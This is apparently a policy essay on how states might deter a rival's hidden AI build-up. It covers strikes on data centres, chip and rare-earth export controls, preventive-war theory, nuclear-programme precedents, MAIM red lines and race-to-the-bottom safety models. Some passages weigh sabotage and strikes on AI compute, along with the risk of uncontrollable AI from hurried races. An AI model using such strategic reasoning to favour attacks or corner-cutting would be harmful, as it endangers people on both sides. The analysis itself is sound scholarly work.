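Until recently, there was little evidence of how well data centres withstand attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. There were earlier claims of cyberattacks, including one in 2024, when hackers linked to Ukraine's security service said they had virtually destroyed a data centre used by the Russian military and energy companies.

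Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were still offline more than six months after Iranian drones struck them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further damage. At first the damage had looked manageable. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described localised disruption, and Amazon said within days that its repairs in the Emirates were making progress.

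In September Amazon admitted that some of the data was gone for good, Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Most customers had already moved to other regions, many of them using backups. The Ukrainian company MiroHost was better prepared. A Russian attack destroyed its data centre in Kyiv on 23 September, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a *Scientific American* article in Ukrainian translation. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

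Attacks on data centres would do little against a side whose advantage lay in an algorithm or a finished model, because backups preserve information. They would do far more against one that needed the machines. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that the sites held Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. Although Russia had partly adapted to sanctions, they could therefore make the damage from a few drones last for years.

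The targets were also small by the standards of advanced AI. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts the capacity of the Kaluga data centre at 63 megawatts. A hidden site with 500,000 H100s would need about ten times that much power. A larger site is easier to hit but takes more drones to disable.

None of these attacks tested whether sabotage deters an AI project. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes them as a new front in war, and the states involved were already fighting. Iranian state media said Iran had hit Amazon sites to find out whether they hosted American military and intelligence work. Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. That exchange suggests that a state attacking data centres should expect to lose some of its own, so the harm may be more mutual than it looks if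 we consider only one side's project.

The attacks have also begun to change how states build, so threats may have started to remove the vulnerability they were meant to exploit. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, the Emirates had planned a single five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. They are now likely to spread most of that capacity across the country, and are considering air defences and underground sites. G42, the state-backed company leading the project, says that work is going as planned. In April Iran had threatened the campus in a video that mapped its location. The location was not public at the time, and two of Reuters's sources confirmed it.

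### Cutting off supplies

Cutting off supply costs the rival export earnings even if nobody retaliates. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. Chinese laboratories lost their best legal source of chips, though some had stockpiles.

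The same month, after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in car motors, missiles and many other products. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. Chinese magnet-makers lost sales, but the value of those sales was tiny compared with the output of the foreign factories that depended on the magnets.

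Washington responded in late May by restricting exports of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft-engine parts. In June the two governments agreed to ease their restrictions, and within weeks the United States lifted those it had imposed in May and said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the H20 decision to the deal on magnets. China kept its licensing system, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it limited some new licences to six months so that it could renew the pressure without an announcement.

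A second round began in September 2025, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. In October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including rules for foreign products containing even traces of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its newest controls for a year. In December Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

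Both sides therefore backed down from their latest steps but kept the older ones. China still required licences for the original seven metals, and the United States still withheld Nvidia's best chips. However, the United States loosened a control on AI chips after China cut off something else, so China, the gainer, had found a way to raise c. That is worrying for anyone hoping to deter a hidden AI build-up by threatening to end chip sales.

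The United States had reasons besides China's hold over magnets to resume chip sales. Nvidia had lobbied hard to return to the Chinese market, and some American officials thought that selling older chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on them. Beijing, however, discouraged its companies from buying the H20 once it was available. In January 2026 its customs officers at first turned the H200 away, according to Reuters, before the government approved some purchases. Threatening to cut off chips is less effective against a gainer that is trying to do without them.

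Each cut-off, or threat of one, also weakens the next, because it pushes customers to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China has invested heavily in its own chip industry for the same reason. This counter-move may therefore work best when the supplier has rarely used it.

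A cut-off of chip sales can hurt a hidden build-up without the rival having to find the building, because it applies to the whole country. But chips that have already arrived keep working. Suppose the gainer and the rival start level, a fifth of the gainer's original chips wear out each year, and the rival's stock doubles annually. If the gainer could get no new chips at all, it would have 40% as much computing power as the rival after one year and 15% after two. In practice, China's own factories would replace some of the lost supply. Even a complete cut-off, which would cripple a ten-year project under a dam, would not stop a laboratory three months from a breakthrough.

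Sabotage can sometimes reach an unknown site too, if it travels with equipment or software the site will use. Natanz was cut off from the internet, and Stuxnet probably got in through contractors. The worm also infected around 100,000 computers elsewhere. A rival that didn't know where the gainer's project was would have to spread its sabotage even more widely, and the sabotage might reach its own companies' data centres.

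The table sets these options beside racing in return and MACD. Its ratings are rough judgments, and they assume that the counter-move works.

| Counter-move | Harm to gainer | Harm to rival | Speed | Reversibility | Reach if the location is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Weeks or months of delay | Low unless the gainer identifies the saboteur | Slow to prepare, quick to act | High, as the gainer can retrain | Sometimes, through shared equipment or software |
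| Open cyberattack | Days to months of lost work | Moderate, mainly from retaliation | Slow to prepare, quick to act | Fairly high, unless it ruins equipment | Rarely |
| Strike on data centres | Months or years, depending on spare and replacement chips | Potentially enormous, from retaliation or war | Hours or days | Very low | No |
| Supply cut-off | Grows over several years | Lost sales at once, counter-embargoes and lost customers later | Slow | High at first, lower once the gainer finds other suppliers | Yes, if the project still needs imports |
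| Racing in return | Loss of its lead, and a share of any AI disaster | The cost of the race and the same risk of disaster | Months or years | Low | Yes, since the rival need not find the project |
| Destruction of compute under MACD | Loss of the compute it had left exposed | Loss of its own exposed compute if the gainer answers in kind | Potentially very fast | Very low | No, though it reaches the gainer's declared sites |

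## Would a state attack a rival's AI project, and could the conflict stay limited?

A strike on data centres might do the attacker very little harm or start a nuclear war, depending on how the other state reacts. As far as anyone knows, no state has attacked another's data centres to stop it from building advanced AI. But several governments have had to decide whether to bomb a nuclear programme, and political scientists have a well-developed theory of why a state might start a war rather than wait.

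### Why fighting now can look better than bargaining later

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both would do better to avoid the destruction by agreeing beforehand on whatever settlement they would reach after a war. They sometimes fail to agree because each side exaggerates its strength and neither knows what the other would accept. But Fearon argues that even well-informed states can go to war if one of them is about to become much stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength.

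In the running example, a rival with L = 8 responds to a build-up, leaving itself at −5 and the gainer at −6. Suppose the gainer instead offers to hand over benefits worth 3.5 after the project finishes, if the rival lets it finish. The gainer would end at 0.5 and the rival at −4.5, so both would do better than if the rival responded. But once the project was finished, the rival could no longer undo the build-up, and the gainer would have no reason to hand over the benefits. A rival that expects this will refuse the deal and respond while it still can.

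The gainer could compensate the rival in advance, but it may not have enough to offer. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces the breakdown of bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power. If the gainer could hand over only 1 before its project was complete, the rival would end at −7 and would still rather respond. With a slower build-up, the gainer could compensate the rival in instalments, and the rival could respond as soon as the gainer missed one. Even this arrangement fails if the project is secret, because the gainer can't offer compensation for a project it denies having.

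Patell and Guest note that in Powell's account, bargaining can fail even when each side has complete information about the other. Better inspections would therefore not remove the motive for a preventive attack, although they would protect states that had built nothing.

A preventive attack differs from a pre-emptive one, which a state launches because it believes its enemy is about to strike. Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai is the usual example of pre-emption. An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, because a half-trained model is not an imminent threat.

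### Would leaders order an attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in RAND's analysis. Leaders would consider what kind of shift in power they expected, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the other state was coming anyway, either as war or as excessive demands once that state had become stronger.

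In the running example, the expected shift and the fear of later conflict both raise L, and c is what the rival loses by attacking. So far the example has assumed that the counter-move always works. If it can fail, the rival risks losing 5 by attacking and another 8 because the build-up survives. A rival with L = 8 should then attack only if its chance of success is above 62.5%, but with L = 100 that threshold falls to 5%. A leader who believed that AI would be decisive might therefore order an attack that was very likely to fail.

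RAND's analysis likewise finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to keep its lead. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing leaders that AI is enormously powerful might also make them more willing to attack.

Burdette and Demelash still judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. RAND's retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. This seems plausible, since a state that already had AGI would know what it could do and might have better weapons, while a state that was behind would be risking war over a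 technology nobody had yet seen. It also means that a gainer who completed a hidden build-up could become the attacker, and a rival that worried about this would have a higher L.

Analysts disagree widely about how likely an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and the RAND working paper at the low end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not stop a project. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Delaney mentions that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence,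 which for now probably keeps L lower in Beijing.

Other sceptics doubt that AI would give a state the victory its rivals fear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Fearon argues that AGI would not give a state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from networks. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues similarly that armies in a conventional war adapt to each other so quickly that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily. Policymakers who agreed would have less reason to attack a rival's AI project or to build their own in secret.

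These arguments only help if leaders believe them. Mueller warns in the same collection that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead a state to attack even if no such strike were technically possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, traces the incentive for preventive war to the belief that AGI is decisive. Rendall and colleagues themselves note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in 1962 over missiles the Soviet Union had secretly shipped to Cuba. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

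According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from gambling while they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Kreps thinks a long, murky period before AGI is the greatest danger, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the danger is the speed of the race. Powell's theory supports Brundage's view, since a fast shift in power leaves less time to bargain. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which a hidden build-up would remove.

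### Four decisions about nuclear programmes

American officials knew by 1963 that China was working on a bomb, and they had photographs of several of its nuclear facilities. In July President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop the programme, or at least tolerate an American attack on it. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how State Department planners then argued against acting alone. They thought a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and that a strike might miss facilities the United States had not found.

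In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October, sooner than American analysts had expected. They had watched China prepare the test site, but in August they judged that the test would probably come after the end of the year because they thought China was still short of bomb material. The United States accepted China's bomb, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either.

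Israel decided differently in 1981. France had built Iraq a reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, and it was close to starting up. Iraq said the reactor was for research, and it had agreed to international inspections. Menachem Begin's government believed the reactor would produce plutonium for bombs, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the United States briefly withheld fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back.

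*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option but had no dedicated weapons programme, and the strike pushed Saddam Hussein into starting a secret one. Without the reactor, his scientists had to take a slower and harder technical route, yet within a decade they were close to being able to build a bomb. It took the 1991 Gulf War, which had other causes, to expose the programme and end it, although a defender of the strike could point out that Iraq still had no bomb when that war began.

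In 2007 Israel showed the United States evidence that Syria was building a reactor, and asked it to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were confident that it was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush preferred diplomacy. Israel destroyed the building that September and said nothing in public, which let Bashar al-Assad deny that the strike had mattered. Syria bulldozed the site, did not retaliate and, as far as outsiders know, never rebuilt the reactor.

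Iran's programme was far larger and better known. In June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. Nine days later the United States bombed three sites, including the enrichment plant inside the mountain near Qom. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and nobody there was killed. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

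The conflict of June 2025 stayed limited for only months. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years. In July Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. By the start of March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again, and Iranian drones were hitting Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

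Of these four targets, only China was a great power, and the United States did not attack it, even though China had no nuclear weapons yet. Iraq and Syria could do little to hurt Israel in return. Iran could do more, but less than a nuclear power could. The record therefore suggests that governments attack when they expect c to be small. None of these cases is a precedent for an American strike on Chinese data centres, or a Chinese strike on American ones. The pattern may not hold for AI, mainly because American planners in 1964 thought they could live with a Chinese bomb. A government that expected AI to be decisive might not think the same about a rival's superintelligence.

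Iraq's response also suggests that one successful strike might not solve the rival's problem. If the gainer learned from an attack how to hide its next project better, d might fall from 0.6 to 0.3. With q at 0.8, dq would then fall from 0.48 to 0.24, below the 0.4 that deterrence requires. The rival would have stopped the first build-up but lost its ability to deter the second. An AI laboratory could also resume work faster than Iraq's physicists did, if its researchers and their algorithms survived and it had spare chips elsewhere.

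### Where to draw the line

Governments could argue about Iran's nuclear program in terms of numbers, because inspectors measured how far Iran had enriched its uranium and everyone knew roughly what level a bomb required. AI research has no such scale. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says MAIM's main flaw is the lack of a clear red line that a rival can monitor.

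The essay lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line: the gainer cannot do what the rival fears without crossing it, the rival can monitor it, and the rival can explain clearly where it is. The other four concern the threat and whether the gainer's leaders respond to what they stand to gain or lose.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. The step from permitted uses, such as AI that writes ordinary software, to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short. The rival would need to monitor the state developing the AI closely and respond very quickly, which MIRI considers practically impossible.

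A gainer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research shows that even fast progress can look gradual. A rival whose red line was full automation would have had no obvious reason to act when that share reached 5% or 15%, and would have none at 40%. In the running example, suppose the gainer divides its build-up into four steps, and the rival loses 2 from each. If the rival looks at each step separately, it will never accept a loss of 5 to prevent a loss of 2, so it will end up losing 8 in total.

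The rival could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible. MIRI gives several reasons why this would not help much. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developer wants it to, so an earlier line would catch ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They can also improve a finished model considerably with further training or better software around it, so a model that tests below the line could cross it later. A foreign government would have to track all this through spies.

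Writers disagree about whether outsiders could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), think a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, making an agreement easier to verify. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often work identically, so inspectors would have to intrude on both military and economic secrets. They favour an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others could verify.

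Vaynman and Volpe are more convincing about AI as companies build it today, because the same data centres and models serve shoppers, soldiers and researchers. Katzke and Futerman could still be right about a government project that had moved away from commercial work. But a gainer with something to hide would have good reason to keep its project in the commercial sector. Distinctive military hardware also wouldn't much help a rival that fears a laboratory is quietly improving its own algorithms.

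Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular. The rival needs inspections to know whether the gainer has crossed the line, but it can only force the gainer to accept them by threatening to punish a crossing it can't yet see. To avoid this problem, the rival would have to threaten something other than the suspected project, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. States tend to resist that kind of blackmail, and the rival would still have to scrutinise any inspections it obtained this way.

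MIRI mainly proposes moving the red line much earlier, to when a state starts making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in data centres. The rival would then be trying to deter the gainer from developing advanced AI at all, rather than from taking the last steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. MIRI accepts that an earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

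An earlier line would be easier to see, and it would leave time for warnings and for the rival to confirm what it had found before acting. But both countries already have large data centres, so the threat would have to make them give something up, which Schelling thought was harder than persuading someone not to start. A line based on chips would also have to be low enough to allow for better algorithms. That would restrict more harmless work and make both governments less likely to agree.

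### Could an attack stay limited?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, object that MAIM risks escalation. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid cannot know whether the intruder wants to interrupt a training run or black out a city at the start of a war. If it expects further attacks, it will start to move its data centres underground. Its rival may then attack sooner, while it still can.

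Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the tension exists with or without MAIM, because states will fear a rival's superintelligence. They are right about the fear, but the objection is about what a policy of sabotage would add to the tension. A government that has spent years preparing to attack foreign laboratories, and has publicly promised to do so, will find it easier to attack and more embarrassing to back down. But two governments that had agreed not to treat a cyberattack on a training run as an act of war would be less likely to overreact to one. MAIM could therefore make matters better or worse, and making them better would require a good deal of agreement between enemies.

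Even a small risk of escalation can outweigh everything else for a rival deciding whether to attack. Suppose the rival loses 1 from carrying out sabotage if the conflict stays limited, and another 500 if it becomes a full war. A rival with L = 8 should attack only if it thinks the chance of war is below 1.4%. With L = 100, it would accept a chance of almost 20%. So if both governments think AI is important but not decisive, each has good reason not to attack the other's laboratories. If they think it is decisive, they might take risks that would make no sense in an ordinary dispute.

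Some evidence suggests that states can keep such attacks under control. Israel's silence in 2007 made it easier for Assad not to retaliate. Iran gave warning before it fired at the base in Qatar, which let it retaliate in public without killing Americans, and President Trump could then end the fighting. Both outcomes depended on the weaker side choosing to stop. China or the United States would have less reason to accept an attack quietly and more ways to retaliate.

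In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. MIRI's essay reports no exercise in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development, though its author had seen only a limited number. The players also didn't risk losing real cities. Still, the result is awkward for MAIM, because the conflict stayed limited partly because neither side was deterred.

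Governments could also discourage attacks by making them less likely to succeed. RAND's analysis of preventive attack recommends data centres that are dispersed, hardened and able to replace one another, so that AGI development would not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise argues for a more resilient American AI industry, drawing on how the superpowers stabilised their Cold War nuclear rivalry.

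Resilience is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires, since Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest data centres to stay vulnerable. It should discourage a rival with L = 8, because it only has to push the chance of a successful attack below 62.5%. It would do little to discourage a rival with L = 100, which would attack at any chance above 5%. It would also protect a gainer that really was trying to dominate everyone else. A government that adopts resilience is therefore betting that a preventive war is a greater danger than an undeterred build-up.

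### Making restraint safe

A gainer also needs assurance that obeying a red line won't hurt it. With d = 0.6, q = 0.8 and no false alarms, building up is worth −0.8 to the gainer on average, so it holds back. But if it expects the rival to use the pause to pull ahead, holding back may be worth −5, and the threat no longer deters it. With these numbers, the threat works only if the gainer expects to lose less than 0.8 by holding back.

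In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest examine restraint in more detail, asking how a United States that leads in AI could avoid being attacked. They want it to convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

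A convincing promise would lower L. If the rival's L fell from 8 to 4, an attack that would set it back by 5 would no longer make sense. But the rival's threat would also stop being credible, so nothing would deter the build-up. That may be acceptable if the leading state means what it says. If it doesn't, it will have removed the danger of an attack until its lead is complete, while giving up very little.

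This is why Patell and Guest put little trust in signals that only cost money. An aggressive state would pay for them at least as willingly as a peaceful one, because it has more to gain from being left alone for a few years. To be useful, a signal must carry a penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise. Public commitments do this to some extent, since a leader who breaks one loses face. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power might not care what other countries thought of it.

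Patell and Guest still think several modest measures together might reassure other countries. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how American AI systems should behave, although developers can't yet make their systems follow them reliably. Regular diplomacy would let other governments check whether American intentions had changed.

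Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025, and foreign governments probably noticed. Patell and Guest warn that such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a quick attack with AI-designed weapons. Patell and Guest would also tighten the rules that let the Pentagon tell only a handful of legislators about its most secret programmes. But such new rules could alarm other countries by suggesting that the United States expected to have AI-designed weapons soon.

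Their stronger proposals are more speculative. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The loss would have to exceed what the United States expected to gain, which in the running example is 4, or 54 if the build-up brought a decisive strategic advantage. Chips that seem valuable today might also look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The United States could also try to take the chips back by force, though it would then have to attack two places at once.

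Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only in response to aggression, and a system that would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. Each proposal also leaves other governments unsure whether America has another powerful AI system that it has not declared. They would have to search the country for hidden compute to rule that out, so the leading state's promise depends on the same kind of inspection it would want from everyone else.

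However, the promise does not have to be perfect. Other governments may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them. Each doubt lowers L, so the promise only has to reassure them enough to make waiting look better than attacking. For a rival with L = 8, that means lowering L to just below 5. The promise might not have to last forever either, since other countries may expect to catch up.

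## Does the threat to race in return deter anyone?

A rival that doesn't want to attack the gainer could threaten to race instead. It would move more of its chips into AI research, shorten its safety tests and try to overtake the gainer. But a hurried race makes it more likely that somebody builds an AI system nobody can control, which would endanger both sides. Of the four counter-moves, this one is closest to Schelling's rocking boat.

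### What an even race is worth

Suppose the two sides are level once the rival starts to race. The gainer is then equally likely to win, with a payoff of 4, or lose, with a payoff of −4, so these average to zero. The race also adds a risk r of a catastrophe with a payoff of −100. The gainer's expected loss is therefore 100r, which is the harm h that the counter-move does to it.

If the gainer believes r is 3%, then h is 3 and the threshold g/(g+h) is 4/7, so dq has to be above 0.57. If it believes r is 0.5%, then h is 0.5 and dq has to be above 0.89. A rival with q = 0.8 could deter a gainer that believes r is 3% by detecting just over 71% of build-ups, but could not deter one that believes r is 0.5% even by detecting every build-up.

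The threat to race in return works best on governments that already fear an AI catastrophe and has little effect on those that dismiss the possibility. But the governments that fear a catastrophe need deterring least, because a hurried secret project of their own would carry some of the same danger.

The rival runs the same risk. If its chances of winning and losing also cancel out, racing leaves it worse off by 100r on average, so c rises along with h. The table assumes both sides agree on r.

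| Risk of catastrophe (r) | Average cost of the race to each side (h and c) | dq needed to deter the gainer | Would a rival with L = 8 race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 1% | 1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3% | 3 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 6% | 6 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 10% | 10 | 0.29 | No |

With d = 0.6 and q = 0.8, the threat works only if r is between about 4.3% and 8%. Below that range, the race wouldn't harm the gainer enough to deter it, and above it, the rival would rather accept the build-up than race. If the rival has L = 3, no value of r works, because the rival would be unwilling to race once r reached 3%.

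In reality the two sides may disagree about r. The threat is strongest when the gainer is frightened of AI and believes that the rival isn't, which makes the threat hard to reinforce with words. If the rival published everything it knew about the dangers of AI to frighten the gainer, the gainer might doubt that such a worried government would ever race.

False alarms are also harder to undo here than in a cartel, where firms can end a price war after a few weeks. If a state wrongly suspects a hidden build-up and starts to race, its rival has a good reason to race too, which creates the build-up the first state feared. Even if both states later stop, they keep what they learned while racing.

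### A rival that can't catch up

Assuming an even race overstates the threat when the gainer has had a secret head start. If the head start gives it an 80% chance of winning and r is 3%, the race leaves the gainer only 0.6 worse off on average, and dq has to be above 0.87. If the gainer expects to win more than 87.5% of the time, it would rather race than hold back, so it won't be deterred even if a response is certain. Late detection therefore weakens this threat even when the gainer hasn't finished, because each month of delay makes the race less even.

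At some point the rival may have no chance of winning the race. RAND researchers use the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead, in which better AI brings wider use and more money to reinvest. Once this cycle is under way, they argue, followers can no longer catch up through policy changes or market competition alone. If so, a rival's threat to race would carry little weight by then, because the rival would expect to lose.

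Whether China could catch up with a secret American project depends heavily on chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but describes Chinese laboratories as not far behind. Even if China's models are close, the country has far less computing power with which to speed up, so an American government considering a hidden build-up might reasonably conclude that China was already going about as fast as its chips allowed.

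### A rival that would race anyway

The United States has the chips to catch up with almost anyone, but its threat to race in return may not deter a rival from a hidden build-up, because it may intend to race whatever the rival does. If so, the rival loses nothing by building up, and it loses the race if it holds back.

Suppose the rival detects every build-up and responds to 80% of them, and r is 3%. If the gainer is sure that the rival isn't already racing, building up is worth −1.6 on average, so it holds back. If the rival is already racing, holding back is worth −7, because the gainer is certain to lose 4 and still faces the risk of catastrophe. Building up gives it an even race, worth −3. The gainer therefore holds back only if it thinks the chance that the rival is already racing is below about 29%.

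Beijing has reason to think that chance is much higher. President Trump has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI wins, and *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an American bid for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government that talks like this has little restraint left to abandon. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, China has some restraint it could threaten to abandon, but it may lack the chips to make the threat frightening.

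A race can also continue after its original purpose is gone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Others found flaws in his calculations, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports that the physicists kept worrying until the first test in July 1945. The United States had built the bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get one, yet it went ahead with the test two months after Germany surrendered.

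### Why racers cut corners

So far r has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how many precautions each side drops to win. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability *minus* safety wins. Disaster is certain if the winner chose safety 0 and impossible if it chose 1, and it harms everyone equally.

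The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks losing to another team would be as bad as a disaster. In the running example, a rival with L = 100 would have an enmity of about 1.

When two teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by taking less care and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. If the teams are exactly level, each keeps undercutting the other's safety until neither takes any precautions.

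Surprisingly, the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capability and their own. Suppose the enmity is 1 and a team's capability can be anything from 0 to 2. A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins, but it knows that doing so would make its own victory more dangerous. Both teams therefore take full precautions, and there is no disaster. If everyone's capability is public, a team with a narrow lead knows it must drop most of its precautions to stay ahead. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 42%.

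This is a problem for a threat to race in return, because the rival needs good intelligence to notice a build-up. Once both sides are racing, they can use the same intelligence to judge how much safety they must give up to win. The model doesn't show that governments should stop watching each other, because its teams are all racing from the start. It therefore leaves out any good that information might do by preventing a race.

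Even within the model, information can help as well as harm, because a leader that learns it is far ahead can be careful and is reckless only when its lead is narrow. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Trager wrote with Emery-Xu and Park, compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more "decisive", meaning that a small lead makes a bigger difference to who wins. Talk of a decisive strategic advantage encourages governments to see the AI race as decisive in this sense.

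### The dangerous runner-up

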